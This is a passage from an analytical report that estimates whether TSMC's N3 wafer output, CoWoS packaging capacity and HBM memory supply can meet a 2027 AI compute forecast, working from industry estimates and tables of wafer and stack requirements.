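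The totals have held up well. TSMC made about 3.45 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2025, up 17% a year from Dean's figure for 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, its rate was 4.3 to 5.2 million a year. The main estimate of the 2027 requirement, 730,000 wafers, is 14 to 17% of that rate, and the stress test of 1.6 million is at most 37%.

But a chip designed for N3 can't use spare N5 capacity. Wei says that designing an advanced chip for a particular process takes two or three years, so a company can't simply move its 2027 accelerator to a line with spare capacity. If most accelerators made for 2027 use N3, the relevant capacity is much smaller than the total.

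### The N3 shortage

In 2026, nearly all the main AI chip families were moving to N3 at about the same time, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis in March (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Nvidia is moving to N3 as Rubin replaces Blackwell, and Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 also use it. AMD was already using N3 for the MI350X and will use it for parts of the MI400, although the MI400's compute dies are on N2. Nvidia's Vera processor and new networking chips, which go in the servers around the accelerators, also need N3 wafers.

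Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including server processors and networking as well as accelerators. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and thought a lack of cleanroom space would prevent it from fully meeting demand for two years. TSMC had been slow to respond to the AI boom, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

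SemiAnalysis sells research on this subject and its figures come from its own models, but TSMC has described the same shortage. In January, Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and had asked him to deal with that before worrying about electricity. In July, he said the gap between demand and supply was "so big". Dean's premise was therefore wrong for N3, and the shortage came about two years earlier than he expected.

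A shortage means that customers want more chips than TSMC can make, and in 2026 they wanted far more than Dean had assumed, so the shortage does not by itself mean that TSMC will make fewer chips than Dean forecast. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. These fall within the roughly 40% of N3 output that does not go to AI, so total N3 output must be at least 1.07 million wafers and AI's share at least 630,000. Dean's forecast requires at most 560,000 wafers for all of 2026's accelerators, on N3 and N5 together. Server processors and networking chips use some of the 630,000, but that figure excludes Blackwell GPUs, which are made on N5 and which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

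### Comparing 2027 with N3 alone

The strictest test assumes that every accelerator sold in 2027 uses N3. The table gives three estimates of N3 output for that year and, for each, the amount AI would receive at an 86% share.

| Assumption about N3 output | Wafers a year | AI's 86% |
|---|---|---|
| No growth since late 2025 (SemiAnalysis's count) | 1.5M | 1.3M |
| 25% annual growth from 2025 | 2.0M | 1.7M |
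| No growth since the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2M–2.6M | 1.9M–2.3M |

The main estimate of 730,000 wafers fits easily within the capacity in every row, as does the 875,000 calculated from Dean's yield. However, both figures cover only the accelerators, and AI's 86% share also has to supply the processors and networking chips used with them.

Chiam and colleagues also estimate that a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers, about 109,000, would make roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. If a Rubin has 2.4 times the H100's silicon, as Dean projected, a wafer should produce about 11 even at Dean's low yield. Yield would have to be about 26% to explain the whole difference, which is implausible for a process that has been in production since 2022. More likely, their estimate includes the N3 silicon in the rest of the server.

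At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the forecast's 10 million Rubin-sized packages would require about 1.56 million N3 wafers. The stress test based on TSMC's revenue gives almost the same figure, though the two calculations have little in common. The agreement may be partly luck, since both use rounded numbers, but it suggests that 1.6 million wafers is a realistic allowance for accelerators and their supporting chips.

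The margin against that figure is thin. N3 would be sufficient if output grew 25% a year from 2025, or if it stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026. It would fall about 240,000 wafers short if output had not grown since late 2025. That last case is hard to reconcile with TSMC's results, because quarterly N3 revenue rose from $8 billion to about $13 billion over the following nine months. Without extra wafers, prices would have had to rise by more than 60% to produce that increase.

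### Where more wafers could come from

**Phone chips.** AI companies could take wafers from phone makers, and to some extent they already have. Rising memory prices make phones more expensive, and in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% in 2026, although suppliers had planned for slight growth. A quarter of the phone makers' wafers would yield 0.7 million Rubins, equivalent to about 4 million H100e at Dean's projected performance, or 7% of the output forecast for 2027. But this can't be added to the table, because an 86% share for AI already requires most phone chips to have left N3.

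It is unclear how far TSMC would prioritize AI customers over phone customers. Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers get clear priority, but Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites". Revenue from smartphones fell from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. Most of AI's gain therefore came from growth in TSMC's overall business rather than from phones.

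**N5 lines.** Converting N5 lines to N3 is faster than building a fab because the cleanroom already exists. If TSMC converted a tenth of its 2025 N5 capacity and each lost N5 wafer yielded one N3 wafer, it would gain about 217,000 N3 wafers a year, nearly enough to close the gap in the table's worst case. SemiWiki notes that Samsung has reportedly fixed the yield problems in its competing 5-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes, which gives some N5 customers another supplier and makes it easier for TSMC to concentrate on N3. But Blackwell also uses N5, so converting too much capacity would reduce Blackwell output before Rubin could replace it.

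TSMC expects the annual capacity of its N2 family to more than double in 2027. Few accelerators designed for N3 could switch to N2 in time, so AI benefits mostly indirectly, as new phone processors move to N2 and free N3 capacity for AI chips. N2 revenue rose from about $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $3.2 billion in the third, so this move is already well under way.

**Samsung and Intel.** Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's rivals have about 10% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. Samsung has won orders for two of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says that moving to a new foundry takes about five years. He has an interest in saying so, but even his shorter estimate from January, two to three years to prepare a design and one to two to ramp up production, means that a company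 that started in 2026 would not get chips from a new foundry in 2027. Terafab, the chip factory planned by Tesla and SpaceX, is even further off, as TSMC was only discussing a role in it in October. Rivals can therefore add to supply in 2027 only through projects that had begun by about 2024.

Nvidia could also keep making its older Blackwell chips. If N3 supply were 240,000 wafers short, the industry would lose about 1.5 million Rubins, or 9 million H100e. Replacing them would take 3.7 million B200s, whose dies would need about 225,000 N5 wafers, roughly a tenth of TSMC's N5 output in 2025. This would be unattractive because each B200 provides less than half the computing power of Dean's Rubin and needs its own packaging and memory. But it means that an N3 shortage would reduce the year's output of computing power by less than the missing wafers would have provided.

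### Are there enough wafers?

TSMC can probably make enough leading-edge wafers to meet the AI 2027 compute forecast. AI accelerators need about 350,000 more wafers in 2027 than they used in 2025. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's N3 output alone grew by the equivalent of 600,000 to 1 million wafers a year. Even if supporting chips double the requirement, there are enough wafers as long as N3 output holds at its recent level and AI customers continue to get most of it.

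Dean was right that TSMC would have enough leading-edge capacity for 25 million dies in 2027, but wrong to assume that logic capacity would not be a constraint until 2028. The industry has much less room to exceed the forecast than his 3% figure implied, because the N3 lines are already full and most of the new fabs will open too late. Wafer supply would hold production below the forecast only if N3 output fell back towards its late-2025 level and TSMC also converted so many N5 lines that Nvidia could not make up the shortfall with Blackwell chips.

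## CoWoS packaging: the requirement and the capacity planned

TSMC's CoWoS lines also have to package the 24 million H100-sized dies for 2027. The formula for CoWoS wafers is:

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Yield currently has little effect on the requirement, much less than the number of packages per wafer. TSMC measures its packages in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC's largest packages in mass production cover 5.5 reticles, and their yield has reached 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If Rubin's yield were 90% instead, the requirement would rise by 9%.

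### How many packages fit on a wafer

Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the size of the parts. It adds up the area of the processor dies and the memory stacks, which measure 11 by 11 millimetres each, works out the dimensions of the interposer, and counts how many fit on the wafer. An H100 has one die of 814 mm² and room for six stacks, for a combined area of about 1,540 mm². A B200 or B300 has two dies and eight stacks, for a combined area of about 2,600 mm².

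The table applies a simple version of this method to four Nvidia accelerators. It uses Dean's projection of 2.4 H100-sized dies for Rubin and twice that for Rubin Ultra.

| Accelerator | H100-sized dies per package | Memory stacks | Packages per CoWoS wafer | H100-sized dies per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 6 | 27–30 | 27–30 |
| B200/B300 | 2 | 8 | 13–17 | 26–34 |
| Rubin | 2.4 | 8 | 11–14 | 26–34 |
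| Rubin Ultra | 4.8 | 16 | 3–6 | 14–29 |

The low counts use the same approximation as for logic dies, which overstates the loss at the wafer's edge for packages this large. The high counts come from arranging the packages in straight rows with 2-millimetre gaps.

Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2025 suggests that the low counts are more realistic. Nvidia sold about 1.2 million Hopper GPUs that year and, if nearly all its fourth-quarter sales were Blackwells, about 3.2 million Blackwells. It also had roughly 1.35 million H20s and H200s that it could not sell because of export controls. Together, these chips would have needed about 340,000 wafers at the low counts and 270,000 at the high ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, some of them for chips it sold in early 2026. That estimate depends on Epoch AI's own assumptions about packages per wafer, but its estimate for 2024,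 187,000 wafers, was within 3% of JPMorgan's 192,000.

A CoWoS wafer thus holds about half as many Blackwells as H100s, and even fewer Rubins. But each of the newer packages contains more silicon, so a wafer holds about as much processor silicon with Rubin as with the H100 (last column). Larger packages would raise the forecast's requirement only if they wasted more of the wafer's edge or had more memory beside each die.

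Rubin Ultra would do the first of these. In March 2025, Nvidia announced plans to release it in the second half of 2027. If built on a single interposer, it would cover about 6.8 reticles. According to 张's account of the October 2026 earnings call, TSMC was mass-producing packages of only five reticles and was still developing versions of nine and 14. TSMC would also have to start packaging by early November 2027 for the chips to count as sold that year. Rubin Ultra is therefore unlikely to make up much of the output for 2027, so the calculations below leave it out.

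### The implied requirement

The 2025-based conversion needs only that year's wafer and die counts. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used about 561,000 CoWoS wafers, 87% of a total of about 645,000. Those wafers carried 12.5 million H100-sized dies, about 22 per wafer.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-sized dies from TSMC | 15.4M | 24M |
| Packages | 7.7M (Blackwell-sized) | 10M (Rubin-sized) |
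| CoWoS wafers, bottom-up, high count per wafer | 460,000 | 730,000 |
| CoWoS wafers, bottom-up, low count per wafer | 600,000 | 930,000 |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025-based | 690,000 | 1.08M |

Nvidia's unsold chips explain much of the difference between the last two rows. They used about 50,000 wafers in 2025 but are not counted in the 12.5 million dies. Without those wafers, the 2025-based requirement for 2027 would be about 980,000 wafers, 6% above the bottom-up figure. Some waste of this kind is likely in any year, so 1.08 million is the better main estimate.

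The figure for 2026 is probably too low. Dean expected the average chip made that year to have 1.64 times the H100's performance density, but Blackwell has only 1.25 times the H100's density. If every chip had Blackwell's density, the year's output would take 19.2 million dies and about 860,000 CoWoS wafers.

Two changes could raise the requirement for 2027. If performance density reached only its trend value of 2.2, the forecast would need 1.18 million wafers. More memory per package would also raise the requirement, because a package with two H100-sized dies and 12 memory stacks has about 19% more area than one with eight. If all packages changed in this way, the requirement would be about 1.28 million wafers. Some accelerators are moving in this direction. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* notes that AMD's MI455X uses more packaging capacity per chip because of its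 modular design.

### What TSMC plans to build

In December 2024, a few months before Dean's forecast appeared, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a projection of 90,000 wpm by the end of 2026. Estimates for that date have since risen by almost half. In March 2026, Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), written for the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's raised target as 125,000 wpm. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wpm.

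There are fewer estimates for the end of 2027. KGI's broker note *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) puts capacity at 170,000 wpm, up from an earlier forecast of 155,000. The reports of 200,000 or more came four months later. The most recent figures, from September, deserve less weight than the others because they come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report.

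| Date | CoWoS capacity at TSMC (wpm) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000 | TrendForce, December 2024 |
| | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| | 125,000 (target) | Zeng, March 2026 |
| | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, June 2026 |
| | over 130,000 | Eastmoney, July 2026 |
| End of 2027 | 170,000 | KGI, March 2026 |
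| | at least 200,000 | Chen, July 2026 |
| | 240,000–260,000 (optimists) | Eastmoney, July 2026 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 |

For the end of 2026, 130,000 is a reasonable figure because it is consistent with all the estimates from June onwards. For the end of 2027, 200,000 seems the best guess and 170,000 a cautious one. If TSMC reaches 260,000 at the end of 2028, steady growth from 130,000 would put it at about 195,000 a year earlier. TrendForce also mentions a TSMC plan to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, which would mean about 208,000 from a base of 130,000.

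TSMC's only public statement about the growth rate is a forecast from its May 2026 technology symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of 80% growth is a 19-fold increase, so TSMC would have needed about 9,000 wpm in 2022 to reach 170,000 in 2027, or 10,600 to reach 200,000. Both starting points are plausible, because Epoch AI puts capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wpm at the end of 2023. Reaching 260,000 would require either growth well above 80% a year or nearly 14,000 wpm in 2022, about as much as TSMC had a year later. The forecast therefore fits the middle of the range better than the top.

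TSMC can expand packaging faster than wafer production, partly by repurposing buildings it already has under way. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reports that TSMC will add a second CoWoS plant at its AP8 site in Tainan and convert to CoWoS a line at AP7 in Chiayi intended for SoIC, a process that stacks chips vertically. TSMC set aside 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the company directs spending to whichever tools are the bottleneck.

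Equipment is a tighter limit. Chen gives a lead time of at least seven to nine months, and the headline of *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, gives eight. A machine that TSMC ordered in July 2026 would arrive between February and April 2027. One ordered in March 2027 would arrive in October at the earliest, leaving almost no time before the early-November cutoff for chips sold that year. In July 2026, TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. This timing supports KGI's expectation that most of 2027's growth will come in the second half of the year. KGI also lists land, trained staff and cleanrooms as constraints.

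Designers cannot always swap one kind of CoWoS capacity for another. The older version, CoWoS-S, uses one large silicon interposer, and Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators depend on it. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges. KGI says that most of the expansion is in CoWoS-L and that CoWoS-S remains constrained, so Nvidia can use the new lines more easily than some of its competitors. This affects which companies make the chips more than it affects the total H100e produced.

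### Comparison with Dean's growth rate

Dean's rate of 1.65x a year for packaging combines a yearly doubling of raw capacity with a 1.2x allowance for difficulty.

He was right that TSMC would exceed its plans. The 90,000 wpm projected in December 2024 implied growth of 1.55x a year from the end of 2024. At 130,000 wpm, the actual rate is about 1.86x. Growth looks likely to slow in 2027, to 1.3x if capacity reaches 170,000 wpm or 1.5x if it reaches 200,000. That would average 1.65x to 1.75x a year over the three years to the end of 2027. Doubling every year from 37,500 wpm would have taken TSMC to 300,000 by then.

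However, the allowance for harder packaging was too large. Dividing by 1.2 each year for three years means that each CoWoS wafer would carry 42% less silicon in 2027 than in 2024. Package sizes imply that the amount barely changes between the H100 and Rubin, and yields are high. Dean therefore overestimated both the growth in raw capacity and how much of it harder packaging would use up. The two errors roughly cancel, so his net rate of 1.65x still looks about right.

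### Server processors and other claims on CoWoS

Accelerators will have to share the new capacity with server processors. AI agents rely on ordinary processors to run software and coordinate their work, and Wei said in July that agents had revived demand for these chips in AI data centres. AMD's next server processor, Venice, uses CoWoS. Analyst estimates in Digital Citizen suggest Venice would use 50,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027, when AMD would ship 6.75 million of the processors, or 25 per wafer. The same 270,000 wafers could package about 2.9 million Rubins, which would supply 17 million H100e at Dean's projected performance.

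These are projections of demand for a product that is only beginning to ship, and AMD may not get that much capacity. But Morgan Stanley forecasts that demand for processors will raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

Some CoWoS capacity also has to be set aside for other products. In 2025, 13% of capacity was unused or went to customers other than the four designers. Subtracting 13% from the planned capacity removes somewhat too much, because Epoch AI thinks the 2025 remainder included AI chips from companies it does not track, and those chips count towards the forecast.

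The next table subtracts both the 13% and Venice's 270,000 wafers. It counts packaging that starts between early November 2026 and early November 2027, in time for sale in 2027. It assumes that TSMC begins 2027 with a capacity of 130,000 wafers per month and, except in the second row, that capacity changes at a steady rate over the year.

| Capacity at the end of 2027 | CoWoS wafers started in time | Left for accelerators |
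|---|---|---|
| 130,000 wpm (no growth in 2027) | 1.55M | 1.08M |
| 170,000 wpm, with all growth after June | 1.61M | 1.13M |
| 170,000 wpm | 1.72M | 1.23M |
| 200,000 wpm | 1.85M | 1.34M |
| 250,000 wpm | 2.07M | 1.53M |

The capacity in every row meets the main requirement of 1.08 million, though with no margin in the first. At 200,000 wpm, TSMC would have 24% more capacity than the forecast needs, enough for about 74 million H100e in 2027 including Chinese production. Only the last two rows would meet the higher requirement of 1.28 million, which assumes more memory in each package.

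Nvidia's Vera server processor could reduce the margin further. Analysts project that Nvidia will ship about 5 million in 2027. If Vera also needs CoWoS, and 25 fit on a wafer as with Venice, it would take another 200,000 wafers. That would leave 1.14 million wafers in the 200,000-wpm case, which is still enough, but only 0.93 million in KGI's case with late growth.

The same method gives sensible results for 2026. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wpm over the year, TSMC could start about 1.09 million wafers in time for chips sold in 2026. Subtracting 13% and then Venice's 50,000 wafers leaves 900,000 for accelerators, compared with a requirement of 690,000 to 860,000. At 22 dies per wafer, that is 20 million dies, or 25 million H100e at Blackwell's density and 33 million at the density Dean expected. The sales data suggest that 2026 output will be about 30 million H100e,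 which is within that range.

### Packaging outside TSMC

TrendForce cites an estimate that TSMC's outside packaging partners would add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. These partners include ASE and Amkor, which TrendForce (2025) named as contributors to the 2025 expansion, and AsiaAI.FYI also lists the Taiwanese foundry UMC. If they ran all of this added capacity throughout 2027, they could process 600,000 to 720,000 wafers, more than twice what Venice is expected to use.

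The outside firms' capacity should not all be counted, because they have often handled only the last step, mounting the finished interposer on its substrate. Extra capacity for that step does not increase the number of accelerators if TSMC's own lines limit the earlier ones. But meeting the forecast would not take much outside capacity. In KGI's case with late growth, the shortfall against the requirement of 1.28 million wafers is about 150,000, a quarter or less of what the outside firms could process in a year.

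Intel offers an alternative called EMIB-T, which connects dies through small silicon bridges built into the substrate and so needs no CoWoS wafer. AsiaAI.FYI describes it as an option for custom chips from Google and Amazon. Moving a million Blackwell-sized packages to Intel would free about 80,000 CoWoS wafers. It is hard to say how many will move by 2027, so the totals here assume none will. TSMC's next packaging process, CoPoS, replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, but TSMC plans only pilot production for mid-2027.

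### A shortage with enough capacity

TSMC can probably supply the packaging that the forecast requires, even though its customers cannot get all the capacity they want. In July Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing process because it would let TSMC sell more logic wafers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September.

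The shortage exists because customers want far more CoWoS wafers than Dean forecast. By Digital Citizen's figures, total demand is about 1.4 million wafers in 2026 and 2.7 million in 2027. TSMC could make 200,000 fewer than customers want in calendar 2026, a gap of 14% of demand. This agrees well with TrendForce, which reports that investors expected the gap to narrow from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year. Dean's forecast of 1.08 million wafers is only 40% of the demand projected for 2027. Nvidia's projected share alone is 1.2 million wafers, enough to package nearly 13 million Rubins, or about 78 million H100e at Dean's projected performance.

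These demand figures may be inflated. Wei said that each customer forecasts honestly but that the total is inaccurate, and TSMC discounts the forecasts when it plans capacity. Even after a large discount, though, demand would exceed what the AI 2027 forecast requires, so TSMC has good reason to carry out its expansion.

Packaging would hold production below the forecast if TSMC added little capacity before the second half of 2027 and accelerators also needed more packaging per die than in 2025. Even then, the outside firms could probably make up most of the shortfall.

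## How many HBM stacks the forecast implies

Dean projects that the supply of high-bandwidth memory will grow 1.65x a year but gives no starting quantity, so the forecast can't be compared directly with a memory maker's plans. The formula for HBM stacks calculates the number of stacks from the number of packages. Multiplying the number of stacks by the gigabytes in each gives the total memory.

The count covers the packages that TSMC's 24 million H100-sized dies would fill in 2027, again assuming a 98% yield. It excludes chips made in China because their memory comes from elsewhere, including a stockpile. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market.

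### Memory in each accelerator

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Gigabytes | Gigabytes per H100-sized die |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| H200 | 6 | 141 | 141 |
| B200 | 8 | 192 | 96 |
| B300 | 8 | 288 | 144 |
| Rubin, at the projected 2.4 dies | 8 | 288 | 120 |
| Rubin, with two reticle-sized dies | 8 | 288 | 137 |
| Rubin Ultra, two-die version | 8 | 192–384 | 91–182 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 192 | – |
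| Amazon Trainium2 | 4 | 96 | – |

The result depends mainly on the ratio in the last column, because the forecast specifies the amount of silicon but not the amount of memory that goes with it. The last two rows have no ratio because Google and Amazon don't publish die areas. Trainium2 has more memory relative to its computing power than the B300, with about 150 gigabytes per H100e compared with 115.

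Rubin has two rows because the real chip is smaller than the one in the forecast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* describes two reticle-sized dies and eight sites for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Two full reticles equal about 2.1 H100-sized dies, while Dean projected 2.4.

Rubin's memory capacity seems settled. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered the chip's memory speed but kept the 288 gigabytes. The version sold in eight-GPU systems, however, lost 300 gigabytes per system, or about one stack per GPU. Nvidia may still need the same number of stacks, since it could be fitting all eight on each GPU and switching one off.

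Nvidia has not settled Rubin Ultra's memory configuration. It first planned four GPU dies and 16 stacks of 64 gigabytes, about a terabyte in all. According to Wccftech, shorter stacks would cut this to 768 gigabytes, and Nvidia has reportedly also halved the design to two GPU dies because the larger package warped and yielded poorly. People with direct knowledge describe tests of at least three versions, some with less memory than Nvidia had announced (Liu and Liu, *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*). TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) lists four candidates: stacks of eight or 12 memory dies, in either HBM4 or the later HBM4E. The table's range assumes that the version with two GPU dies keeps eight stacks. Most recently, Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia is moving towards the shorter stacks. The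 choice will have little effect on this estimate, because few Rubin Ultras are likely to ship in 2027.

### The requirement for 2026 and 2027

| | Packages | HBM stacks | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all B300s | 7.7M | 63M | 2.3B |
| 2026, all B300s, at Blackwell's actual density | 9.6M | 78M | 2.8B |
| 2027, Rubin at 2.4 dies | 10M | 82M | 2.9B |
| 2027, Rubin with two reticle-sized dies | 11.4M | 93M | 3.3B |

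Ten million packages with eight stacks each would need 80 million stacks, or 82 million allowing for packaging losses. At 36 gigabytes a stack, the 80 million stacks hold 2.9 billion gigabytes. All 25 million dies in the production table, including the Chinese ones, would make 10.4 million packages. Before losses, those would need 83 million stacks, which hold 3.0 billion gigabytes.

The smaller Rubin needs more memory in total because the same silicon fills more packages, each of which still takes eight stacks. If performance density reached only its trend value of 2.2, the requirement in the last row would rise from 3.3 billion to 3.6 billion gigabytes.

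The forecast has output of computing power rising 2.4x from 2026 to 2027, but the memory needed rises only 4% to 48%, depending on which rows one compares. A B300 has 115 gigabytes of memory for each H100e, while a two-die Rubin at the forecast's density has 57.

If the industry sells 30 million H100e in 2026 and every chip resembles a B300, it will use about 98 million HBM stacks and 3.5 billion gigabytes of memory. Actual memory use is probably lower, because the B200 and Google's TPU v7 carry only 192 gigabytes each. Still, the forecast for 2027 may need no more memory than chip designers are already using.

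### The forecast's own memory-heavy chip

Dean did expect chips with far more memory. An analysis of how fast AI models could run in 2027 lists a version of Rubin with 768 gigabytes of memory in 12 stacks of 16 dies each. About 10 million of these would need 122 million stacks. They would hold 7.8 billion gigabytes, almost three times as much memory as the same number of ordinary Rubins.

This high case is hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. The supplement doesn't give the chip's die area, but if it has 2.4 H100-sized dies, it carries 320 gigabytes per die. The supplement's hypothetical 2027 specialised inference chip has a similar ratio. Chip area grows 4.5x between 2024 and 2027. Even if the average chip of 2024 had carried as much memory per die as an H200, supplying 320 gigabytes per die in 2027 would require a tenfold increase in memory output. Dean's rate of 2x a year,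 before any allowance for difficulty, gives only an eightfold increase, so this chip could not have been typical of production in 2027 even on Dean's assumptions. If the chip had twice the silicon, like the original Rubin Ultra, the requirement would halve to 61 million stacks and 3.9 billion gigabytes, which fits that growth rate much more easily.

If the annual doubling is in gigabytes, dividing it by 1.2 each year for difficulty allows for memory per die to grow by about 1.7x over the three years. Memory per die grows by 1.7x from the H100 to the two-die Rubin, so the ordinary Rubin fits well.

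### What 2025 implies

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because Micron gave the market's size that way, as $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The four American designers used an estimated $31.5 billion of the 2025 total. Their share rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, and reached 97% in the last quarter. The annual figure looks fairly reliable. Epoch AI sees only about a 5% chance that the four designers' estimated use exceeded the whole supply, and its estimate of Nvidia's share, 69%, is close to TrendForce's 68%.

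Dividing dollars by a price per gigabyte gives gigabytes. Epoch AI doesn't print the price it used for HBM3E, the generation in most of 2025's chips, but its other figures allow two estimates:

- An H200 cost $3,480 to make. The processor die accounts for roughly $450 of that, packaging for $430, and the board and power parts for perhaps another $450. This leaves about $2,150 for 141 gigabytes, or $15 each.
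- Amazon used about 6% of the market, or $2.1 billion. That paid for the memory in roughly 1.2 million Trainium2s, some of them sold early in 2026. With packaging losses, these needed 118 million gigabytes, at $18 each.

The brokerage Bernstein provides an outside check. According to a Wccftech headline, it warned that HBM4 prices would triple to $53 a gigabyte, which implies a starting price of about $18.

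At $15 to $18 per gigabyte, the $31.5 billion bought 1.75 to 2.1 billion gigabytes. Spread over the 12.5 million H100-sized dies made from 2025's components, that is 140 to 168 gigabytes per die. This is suspiciously high, because the B300 has 144 gigabytes per die and many of the year's chips were B200s, which have 96.

Inventories explain most of the excess. Nvidia's share of the spending was $24.3 billion, enough for 1.35 billion to 1.6 billion gigabytes, and its memory can be traced roughly as follows:

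| Where Nvidia's memory went | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 3.2M Blackwells and 1.2M Hoppers sold in 2025 | 0.88B |
| H20s and H200s held back by export controls | 0.16B |
| Other inventory in January 2026 | 0.4B–0.5B |
| Less memory already used in 2024 for chips sold in early 2025 | −0.1B |
| Total | about 1.4B |

The first row assumes that 40% of the Blackwells were B300s, which had reached 63% of unit sales by the fourth quarter. The inventory row is a rougher estimate. Besides finished and half-finished goods, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that HBM waiting for a processor made up about half of the raw materials meant for GPUs, and that 70% of the half-finished chips already had their memory. It puts memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. These figures imply that Nvidia had about $7 billion of memory in stock. The total of 1.4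 billion gigabytes matches the spending if the price was near $18 per gigabyte. At $15, the spending would have bought about 0.2 billion gigabytes more than that total.

Multiplying the four designers' 2025 memory use by 1.9, the factor by which the number of dies grows from 2025 to 2027, gives a requirement of 3.4 billion to 4.0 billion gigabytes. Excluding the chips Nvidia couldn't sell and the memory it hadn't yet used lowers the range to 2.9 billion to 3.5 billion, which includes both bottom-up figures for 2027. The best estimate is therefore 3.3 billion gigabytes, or 93 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. A cautious upper figure is 4.0 billion gigabytes, which allows for designers continuing to build up inventory.

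Spending on HBM will be a poor guide to supply from here on. At $53 a gigabyte, 3.3 billion gigabytes would cost about $175 billion, which is five times the value of the whole HBM market in 2025, but would provide only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much memory as was sold that year.

### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes so much silicon

Memory makers produce HBM on the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. In December 2025 Micron described a "three-to-one trade ratio" with DDR5, the current standard form of DRAM, meaning that a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5. By June 2026 Micron put the ratio above three and said it rises with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026).

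About half of the effect comes from the design of the die. Each layer in a stack must pass power and data to the layers above it through vertical wires called through-silicon vias, which take up space that could have held memory. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data.

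Stacking adds another loss, because one bad bond can ruin all the dies in a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-high stacks work. Patel and colleagues give 87% for 12-high stacks. Compounding 99% over 12 bonds gives 89%, but the lower figure is safer because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a tall one. Dividing 1.85 by 0.87 brings the ratio to 2.1.

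The ratio rises from 2.1 to three only if HBM dies also fail more often than ordinary ones before stacking. If 90% of ordinary DRAM dies work, a ratio of three implies that about 64% of HBM dies do. No manufacturer publishes this figure, but Patel and colleagues believe that HBM loses more dies in wafer production than in stacking, and that all three suppliers' HBM yields are well below their yields on conventional memory. Three to one is therefore plausible, but only the 1.85 was measured directly, and it compares older products.

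### From stacks to DRAM wafers

An HBM4 die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, so a 36-gigabyte stack contains 12 of them. The 93 million stacks for 2027 therefore contain 1.1 billion working dies. An HBM4E die holds a third more than an HBM4 die, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026).

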